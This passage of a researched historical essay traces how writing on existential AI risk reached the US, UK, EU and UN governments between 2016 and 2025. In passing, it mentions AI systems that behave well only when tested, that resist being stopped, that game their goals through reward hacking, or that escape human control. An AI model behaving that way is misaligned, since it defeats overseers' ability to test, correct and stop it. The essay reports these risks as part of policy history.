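The last case is difficult because, as Anthropic conceded, a world in which alignment is impossible might not look different from one in which it is easy until very powerful systems exist. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic hoped to tell these apart through *mechanistic interpretability*, working out what a neural network is computing from its internal parts. It called this a "big, risky bet". If the bet fails, the experiments that justify building frontier models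 may not reveal the danger in time.

Andy Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, that it did not discuss incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that any claim that they would resist these would need a long justification. He also wanted to know how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. Anthropic had mentioned competitive races and said that its concerns influenced its governance and hiring, but it did not explain what would happen if its investors wanted to move faster. The objection is serious because the company needs hundreds of millions of dollars to carry out its safety plan.

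The essay appeared two years after Anthropic was founded, in the month the company opened Claude to customers, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic justified itself than of why it was founded. The 2021 announcement is a better guide to the original plan. In it, Dario Amodei already spoke of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploying them. He did not mention extinction, superintelligence or a race.

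### The White House report of 2016

The US government had considered the same warnings five years before Anthropic was founded. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to its request for public comments.

The institutes that had produced much of the risk writing used this opening. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of their responses. Bostrom proposed four research topics he called "shovel ready", including *interruptibility* (how to keep a system from resisting people who want to stop it) and *reward hacking* (when a system satisfies the letter of its goal in a destructive way). Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted researchers to look for ways a system might fail, as computer-security experts do, instead of building it and seeing what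 happens.

Others wrote in to disagree with Bostrom. The AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, said that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as his book described it, and that false fears should not limit research. The US Chamber of Commerce called fears of rogue AI hypothetical and thought they rested on a belief that machines could become sentient. Bostrom's argument does not require machines to be sentient.

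The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. The report described the intelligence explosion fairly and acknowledged that it could in theory end in human extinction, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

They reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and fund some research on longer-term ones. If so, officials don't need to decide whether Bostrom is right. But the argument holds only if every policy worth considering would be sensible either way. The agency and safeguards that Altman wanted in 2015 fail that test, because they would be wasteful if superhuman AI were a fantasy, though perhaps essential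 otherwise.

The officials could set such ideas aside because they thought there was plenty of time. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the officials also cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. They called these predictions highly uncertain, with some reason. Some of the evidence for not acting on risk researchers' warnings came from risk researchers themselves. A review of 95 AI forecasts by Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues, which the officials also cited, found that most forecasters since 1950 had expected general AI in "the next 20 years".

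Risk writing most clearly influenced a modest proposal to watch for signs of progress. The officials asked researchers at the workshops what would show that general AI was approaching. Some suggested a robot that could do the full range of household chores, and others suggested a system that could apply what it had learned on one task to another. The report recommended that a government subcommittee track such milestones and update senior officials, and that companies tell the government when one was near.

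Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee that drafted the report, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser, was its executive secretary. They decided what went in, not the writers who had given the warnings. President Obama made a similar proposal that autumn when *Wired* asked him about superintelligence. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks of general intelligence, because people could then see it coming over several decades and "figure it out". He named Elon Musk as someone who had raised the concern with him. The report also mentioned warnings from "influential industry leaders". Bostrom's argument seems to have reached the top of the government mostly through Musk, who had read it.

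In the report's most definite request for money, the officials argued that the government should spend more on AI research, partly because it would bring faster progress. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The officials quoted Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

The administration had 100 days left in office when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its report on AI. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the report underestimated AI's impact and so made weak recommendations on openness. MIRI called the report "very promising", presumably because any official acknowledgement was new.

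### *The Precipice* and a speech about climate

Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford and a founder of the effective altruism movement, published *The Precipice* in 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Most of that risk came from AI that is not aligned with human values, which he put at one in ten. He has explained the one-in-ten figure as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. These estimates are his own judgments, and he did not claim they were precise.

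Ord had unusually good access to government for a philosopher, and had advised the British Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. At the United Nations on 22 September 2021, Prime Minister Boris Johnson compared humanity to a 16-year-old and quoted Ord by name as saying that we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble.

Johnson took an image from Ord's book but did not adopt its priorities. His speech was about climate change, and he was trying to win commitments before the Glasgow climate summit, which opened less than six weeks later. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of his figure for AI.

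The quotation is strong evidence that Johnson or a speechwriter had encountered Ord's work, but no evidence that it changed what Johnson thought about AI. He had already used AI to frighten the same assembly in September 2019, before *The Precipice* came out, when he wondered aloud about "pink-eyed terminators" sent from the future.

### The British strategy

On the day of Johnson's speech, his government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021), which did take up the warning. The strategy states near the end that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". American officials had considered that risk five years earlier and decided it should have little effect on policy. The British government promised to assess it across government, monitor AI progress more closely and work with security agencies and researchers to prevent catastrophic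 risks.

The drafters had clearly read some of the risk literature. They used its term "non-aligned", and their notes cite *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI, and "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", Dafoe and Russell's 2016 reply to Etzioni. These citations show that the officials had such writing to hand, but they don't prove that either text inspired the sentence about AGI. Both citations appear in an early part of the strategy, and the AGI sentence has no note of its own.

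It is less clear who brought it to them. The government said that its AI Council, a group of outside experts, and a survey the Council ran with the Alan Turing Institute played a central role in gathering evidence. Ord's advisory work is another possible route. Johnson's speech can't have been the source, because officials must have drafted the strategy before he gave it.

Alongside the warning, ministers set out a much larger ambition, to make Britain an "AI superpower" with the most "pro-innovation" regulation in the world. They mentioned £1 million for research on data trusts, but gave no figure next to the actions on long-term safety. They scheduled the work on catastrophic risks for at least a year away, and gave the existing Office for AI the job of coordinating risk assessment.

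### The United Nations and the results

That same month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for international cooperation. He used the term "existential risk" more freely than either national government, and wanted the UN to define and identify such risks and report on global dangers every five years. But he discussed AI mainly as part of a proposed agreement on digital technology, under which countries would regulate it in line with shared values. "Existential risk" had become a general term that also covered pandemics and nuclear war, so the plan is weak evidence that any warning about AI had influenced him.

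The last column of this table grades the evidence that risk writing helped to produce the actions beside it.

| Document | Money for long-term AI risk | New law | Staff and duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Research recommended, no sum given | None | Existing subcommittee to track milestones | Moderate |
| UK strategy, 2021 | No sum given | None | Existing Office for AI to coordinate risk assessment | Moderate |
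| *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | None | None | Proposed report on global risks every five years | Weak |

The British government had also promised to set out its position on regulating AI in a White Paper in early 2022. It published the paper in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

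## Open letters and essays that reached governments in 2023

In its White Paper of March 2023, the British government mentioned existential risk from AI only in passing, as high in impact but low in probability. In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech about humanity losing control of a superintelligence and possibly going extinct, according to *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023). Four short texts had come out between late March and the end of May. Legislators answered one in writing, heads of government quoted another, and a third was by someone who went on to work for Sunak. But millions of people had also begun using ChatGPT, and politicians could see what it did without reading about extinction.

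### The pause letter and the European Parliament

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had distributed Musk's $10 million in 2015, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. It is dated 22 March but became public a week later. The signatories claimed that AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could understand or reliably control. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now." They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. They also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, official tracking of large concentrations of computing power, independent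 audits and public money for safety research.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio. In the first days, some signatures turned out to be fake, and some researchers whose work the letter cited said they disagreed with it.

No laboratory paused. The Guardian (2023) reported that six months later Max Tegmark, who had organized the letter, said executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected them to stop. Because the letter's main demand had failed, he had an obvious reason to recall his hopes as modest. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI, though voters' growing unease could also have come from using AI products.

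The clearest official response came from Brussels, where the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. On 17 April (the date given by Agence Europe), twelve members published a reply, including Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were steering the Act through Parliament. In their letter (European Parliament, 2023), they said they shared some of the signatories' concerns but not the "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called the core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This was a generous reading, because the signatories had mainly asked for a pause, which the members did not call for.

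Instead, they promised to add rules to the Act for *foundation models*, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a world summit on AI. They also urged companies to keep control of what they were building.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, its maker must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The preamble lists problems of control and of "alignment with human intent" among the risks, but the Act does not pause training.

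The pause letter is only one possible cause of these rules. The EU's member governments had already put general-purpose AI into their own draft in December 2022. A separate group of AI experts had just urged the EU to widen the Act, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). The twelve members wrote that rapid improvement in AI, and the public's new access to it, had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and mentioned the open letter only afterwards. So there is moderate evidence that the letter influenced their promise, and weak evidence that it changed the law.

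### Yudkowsky's essay and the White House briefing

Eliezer Yudkowsky refrained from signing the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay that TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that researchers could not learn from their first failure with a superhuman system, as they usually can from failures, because it would kill everyone. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

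Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in TIME called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. He wanted governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and lower the legal limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days after the essay appeared, he denied that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first and added that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

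The essay came up at a White House press briefing the next day, 30 March. According to the transcript, a reporter first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the pause letter's signatories wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, said that the administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published the previous October, already addressed many of their concerns. The reporter then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction, attributing it to an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good".

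People laughed, and Jean-Pierre complimented the reporter on his delivery. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times during the exchange and ended it with "Thank you for the drama." The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic" and returned to the subject of an American journalist detained in Russia.

This is strong evidence that Jean-Pierre, the president's press secretary, heard the essay's main claim. No later official act can be tied to the essay. She could say that the government had a document covering the pause letter's concerns, but she had nothing to offer someone who wanted a worldwide ban enforced by airstrikes.

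### Ian Hogarth and the taskforce

In mid-April, Ian Hogarth, the investor who had read Bostrom's book on a plane, published a long essay in the *Financial Times*, a newspaper read by ministers and bankers. He wrote about what he called "God-like AI", a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He thought a few companies were racing to build one without knowing how to do so safely. In 2021, by his count, only about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment. He also quoted Shane Legg's 2011 reply to an emailed questionnaire, which ranked AI as the century's top risk.

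Hogarth suggested confining work on such AI to one highly secure facility, "the Island", and banning it everywhere else. A system could leave the Island only once its makers had proved it safe. He also urged officials to question the heads of AI companies under oath. He had signed the pause letter and was a small shareholder in Anthropic. He traced his alarm to a dinner in London that February, when a researcher told him AGI was possible "from now onwards". His worries had been building for years, but he did not credit them to any one book.

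On 18 June the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers cited the annual *State of AI* report he had co-written since 2018, his experience of starting companies and his connections in the industry. Sunak called him "one of the leading figures in UK tech", but neither he nor the other ministers mentioned the essay.

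He had other qualifications too. His 2018 essay "AI Nationalism" asked whether Britain should have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind, as the AI Now Institute has noted. A government looking for a technologist with opinions about British AI policy could have found him without his *Financial Times* essay. That essay plausibly helped, given its timing and the match between its subject and the job. A government that wanted to keep quiet about its fears probably would not have chosen him two months after he published it. But without testimony from somebody involved in the choice, the evidence that the essay got him the post is weak.

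The taskforce didn't come from the essay either. TIME reported that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the government, helped design it that spring. The government committed £100 million to it in April, at first largely to build up Britain's own AI capability.

Hogarth's beliefs probably mattered more once he had the job. The taskforce gave more weight to safety after he arrived, and he cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction from that spring when he asked researchers to join. According to Computer Weekly, the taskforce soon had staff who had worked at the Center and at Stuart Russell's research centre. The evidence that his views influenced the taskforce's direction is moderate, because Sunak had also become interested in safety by then. Because of the post, Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, according to the government.

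### Altman's warning in the Senate

On 16 May, between Hogarth's essay and his appointment, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

The post was about extinction, but Altman answered the question about jobs without correcting the senator's interpretation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, though he signed a statement about it within two weeks.

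Altman also proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, much like the one he had wanted in 2015. Congress did not create one that year. The hearing is strong evidence that a senator, or at least his staff, had found Altman's warning, but its point was lost when the senator read it aloud.

### The extinction statement and Bletchley Park

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the shortest of the four texts, a single sentence, on 30 May. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

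The statement proposed no particular law and gave no reasons. Its authority came entirely from its signatories, and Sunak seems to have taken it that way. When it was released, he said the government was looking very carefully at the risk, and in June he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us".

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes an earlier meeting between Sunak and the three chief executives in Downing Street. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised them by asking about a declaration they had signed that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to give the government access to new models before release. The account relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting.

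The story is not firm evidence that the statement produced the access agreement, because the dates don't quite fit. According to the same article, the meeting took place about three weeks before the June conference, which opened on the 12th, and so about a week before the statement came out. Sunak may have seen an early copy, since the organizers had to collect signatures before publishing it. Or the two sources, speaking more than a year later, may have merged two conversations.

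Sunak announced a world summit on AI safety in early June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic", with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk fresh in their minds. Von der Leyen quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September and proposed an international panel of scientists to assess AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, but added that people should not lose sleep over extinction.

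Before the summit, Sunak pressed other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. He largely succeeded, as 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November accepting that the most advanced AI could do serious and even catastrophic harm. The signatories included the United States and China, but the declaration did not require them to act. Sunak also said that companies would give governments early access to their systems, which he had already announced in June, but Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found the details thin.

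The quotations are strong evidence that the statement reached both leaders or their speechwriters. There is moderate evidence that it influenced Sunak's decision to hold the summit. He publicly took the signatories' fears seriously within days of the announcement, but in April members of the European Parliament had already asked for a summit, and he also wanted a field in which Britain could lead the world.

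### ChatGPT, lobbying and a film

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explains why these letters and essays reached governments in 2023 better than any text does. Bostrom's book had been available for nine years, and British research institutes had been telling the government about existential risks for much of that time. Haydn Belfield, who worked at one of them in Cambridge, said he was not sure they had got any better at it, but thought the world had got worse. His remark deserves some weight because someone in his position would normally want to take the credit.

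The new systems themselves also impressed officials' advisers. Clarke (2025) writes in *Matt Clifford* that in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, the investor Reid Hoffman showed Clifford a demonstration on his laptop, and Clifford had the program write a dialogue between God and the pope. Clifford later helped design the taskforce, and the demonstration may have done more to interest him in AI policy than an essay did.

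But ChatGPT alone would not have led governments to discuss extinction as well as issues such as cheating in schools and copyright. For that, they needed someone to tell them where the technology might lead.

Governments often heard about AI risk from the AI companies themselves. Critics in 2023 worried that the companies were using distant dangers to steer governments away from rules on existing products and towards licences that new competitors would struggle to get. That July, researchers from two British policy institutes wrote a paper on regulating the most powerful models with co-authors from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and one of the institutes presented it in Downing Street. It is hard to separate the influence of lobbying from that of public warnings, because the chief executives who met Sunak were also the most important signatories of the statement on extinction risk. Some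 of them, including Altman, had feared AI long before they had anything to gain from regulation, so they probably did not invent their concern, though self-interest may also have motivated them in 2023.

Fiction also had a part. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David that summer. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried already, he would have found plenty more to worry about. The anecdote is weak evidence that the film changed the order, which officials were already preparing, but much of the evidence that the essays influenced policy is about as weak.

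### Whether the warnings distracted from present harms

Many researchers objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and the spread of false information. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called such talk "a really dangerous distraction". An institute founded by Timnit Gebru, whose work the pause letter cited, dismissed the idea of existentially dangerous AI as hype that helped companies attract money.

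Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. They then reported how much various dangers worried them. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

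This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It does not settle what happens inside a government, where a minister has to divide a budget and a summit has a limited number of sessions. Reading a headline for a survey is also much less exposure than months of news about extinction.

The record on the summit is mixed. Clifford told a UK Parliament committee that its agenda had covered bias, discrimination and election interference as well as misuse of powerful systems. He had helped organize the summit and was defending it, but his account is easy to check against the agenda. Later events make the critics' fear look better founded. In February 2025 the government announced that the successor to Hogarth's taskforce "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth maintained that the body had concentrated on security from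 the start, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had previously studied whether AI could reinforce social biases and had invited applications for grants on the subject. By the time of the announcement, however, the government was talking mostly about security, so the decision can't simply be blamed on essays about extinction.

### What became of the institutions

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. Henry de Zoete, then the prime minister's adviser on AI, set it up, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. The institute was the first government body with the staff to test leading models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or the ability to escape human control. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release.

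The UK's AI Safety Institute had less power over the companies than its reputation suggested. In 2023 officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request when they found they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They also got the companies to promise not to keep logs of the tests, because a company that could see the tests might adjust its model to pass them. The institute often keeps its results private, and according to TIME it had not yet shown that its testing made AI systems safer. The "Island" proposal in Ian Hogarth's essay would have closed the laboratories and moved their work under government control, whereas the institute he chaired depended on the companies' goodwill.

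After winning the 2024 election, Labour kept the institute that the previous government had created and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute lists Hogarth as its chair and reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* cites Hogarth's original taskforce as a precedent for a new one.

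The Biden administration set up an American counterpart at the same time with about a tenth of the money, but it did less well. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that June his administration removed "safety" from the institute's name.

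## Situational Awareness and the national-security case for a race, 2024–2025

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner described advanced AI as a weapon that the United States had to build before China did, whereas the open letters of 2023 had described it as a danger to everyone. Aschenbrenner, then in his early twenties, had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he said he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak.

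Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, while he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI. He dedicated the series to Ilya Sutskever and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on AI races. He agreed with them that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, but he concluded that America should build it faster and in secret.

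### Counting to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power used for the best models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. He estimated that better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computing, added another half. Together these give a tenfold annual increase in what he called effective compute, or 10,000-fold over four years. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* he forecast about 100,000-fold, so he must have expected faster growth than these rounded rates.

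Aschenbrenner added the gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing whatever keeps a model from using abilities it already has. One example is turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out a whole project.

GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2, and Aschenbrenner compared the difference between them to that between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected a similar jump by 2027 and called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". He argued that companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies of the AGI as AI researchers, which might do a decade's work on algorithms in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's work would make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

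The growth rates are easier to check than the comparison with schoolchildren, because there is no standard unit for the difference in ability between a preschooler and a teenager. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, disputed both the 2027 date and the claim that the models reason. Aschenbrenner had admitted that companies were running out of text to train on and that simply enlarging existing models would stop working, but he expected new methods to solve this.

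Aschenbrenner did well in forecasting that models would use more computation while producing answers, a prediction listed in Philipp Dubach's later scorecard, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. OpenAI released o1, which worked this way, three months after the essay. The intelligence explosion is a much bigger claim. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips to run experiments, so their number alone doesn't guarantee a decade's progress in a year.

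Much of this was the old idea of the singularity, as a critic observed that June in *The AI guys meet national security*. The newer part of Aschenbrenner's argument was about China.

### Why a dangerous technology had to come quickly

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years, a country that got superintelligence one to three years before its rivals would have a comparable advantage. He thought that country could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons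 before the rival could use them.

Aschenbrenner also wanted America to move fast early and build a lead so that it could slow down later for safety. He considered the control of superintelligence an unsolved but solvable problem, and thought developers might have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to work on it. A country that was two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but a country that was only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably carry on without the delay.

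"Racing to the Precipice", the 2013 paper that modeled an AI race, describes the same danger of a leader gambling on safety because a rival is close behind, but it recommends that rivals build trust. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He noted that the arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, however, a country that cheats on a ban wins outright, and every signatory knows it. He thought China would negotiate only once it had clearly lost.

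Aschenbrenner also argued for secrecy, because a lead is worth little if a rival can copy it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he called for protecting the weights of finished models and the algorithms behind them. He thought the algorithms could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more chips. He reported that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that an outsider could learn them at a San Francisco party or by looking through an office window. He predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

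He proposed measures including data centres with no outside connection and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built for handling state secrets. He conceded that this might slow American research by 10%, but thought the country would do better to keep 90% of its progress to itself than to share all of it with China.

Aschenbrenner's plan is weakest at the point where the racing is supposed to stop. He imagined officials facing ambiguous safety test results and intelligence reports that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead. He left open whether they should delay the next training run by three months. Leaders who had spent trillions of dollars on being first, and had told the public that freedom depended on it, would find it very hard to wait.

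### A government project by 2028

Aschenbrenner did not think a startup could manage any of this. In *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would run an AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture with the AI companies and cloud providers, and did not necessarily expect the state to own the laboratories. The companies would join more or less "voluntarily".

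Aschenbrenner had reasons besides espionage for wanting the government to control the development of superintelligence. He argued that a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders had kept government power in check for centuries. He thought regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. He was not confident that the government would be competent, but he preferred it to private companies.

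*Situational Awareness* cited the American response to Covid as evidence that Washington would act on AI. In late February 2020, hardly anyone in power took the virus seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project had also started slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

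Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction and not a recommendation. But he also called the Project the only sane option and wrote that if it was inevitable, "earlier seems better".

A critic replied in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* that AI might be "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and knowledge. Governments could then keep their military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Aschenbrenner's own example of Boeing supports the critic, since the company built bombers and airliners from related technology and the government did not have to run the airliner business. The comparison with airliners fails, however, if the model that answers a company's customers could also design a weapon for anyone who asked.

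### Readers in Washington

Only a few of the essay's readers are on record, although people often describe it as widely read in Washington. Within three weeks of its publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it speculative but a useful guide to high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, promoted it on X that September, six weeks before her father won the presidency again. A commenter on the forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* guessed that her endorsement might matter more than any official report because Donald Trump values personal loyalty so much. The guess is reasonable, but no one has linked any decision to her post.

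The clearest citation of *Situational Awareness* is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies. The notes on one page link to Ivanka Trump's post, the essay and a congressional commission's report on China. Gladstone took the idea of a government project seriously and examined how it could fail, warning that a project built from existing components might put Chinese "trojan horses", or hidden means of sabotage, inside its data centres.

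Gladstone developed its worries about security independently of Aschenbrenner. Five days after he published Situational Awareness, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm had already questioned insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. Officials who heard about weak security at AI companies could therefore have learned of it from Gladstone rather than from the essay.

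Military writers were making similar arguments. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, and *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, warns of spies and a Chinese monopoly on AGI. Aschenbrenner also used the phrase "free world", but it dates from the Cold War, so it is poor evidence of borrowing. Some safety researchers also began to plan for his scenario. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out seven precautions for the US government if it takes direct control of AGI development.

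There is strong evidence that the essay reached the president's family and at least one firm of government advisers, but only weak evidence that it changed an official decision.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei published a gentler version of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for health, poverty and work. He thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. In a section on rivalry between states, he called for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries.

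The coalition could then both pressure other countries and reward them. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the two parts of the plan, "robust military superiority" and a readiness to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. The post compares this military superiority with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner had proposed a similar bargain, modelled on the Atoms for Peace programme, in which other countries would get peaceful uses of superintelligence if they gave up building their own.

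Amodei, who ran Anthropic, did not ask the government to take over the AI laboratories. He also had a commercial interest in keeping chips from Chinese competitors, though that does not make his case for doing so wrong. It is impossible to tell whether he took any ideas from Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner's acknowledgements include Avital Balwit, who worked for Amodei, so ideas could have passed in either direction.

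Max Tegmark, who had organized the pause letter, replied that nobody knew how to control superintelligence, so a coalition that won the race would lose control of what it had built. The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can solve alignment within the time a lead provides. If they can, it matters a great deal who is ahead, but otherwise the result is a disaster no matter who leads.

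Amodei made the argument to policymakers himself. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote a newspaper article urging the new administration to keep advanced chips from China. In March Anthropic made the same case in its advice to the White House on AI policy, which described powerful AI in terms close to those of Amodei's essay. This is strong evidence that officials received his argument, but not that they accepted it.

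### The Commission's Manhattan Project

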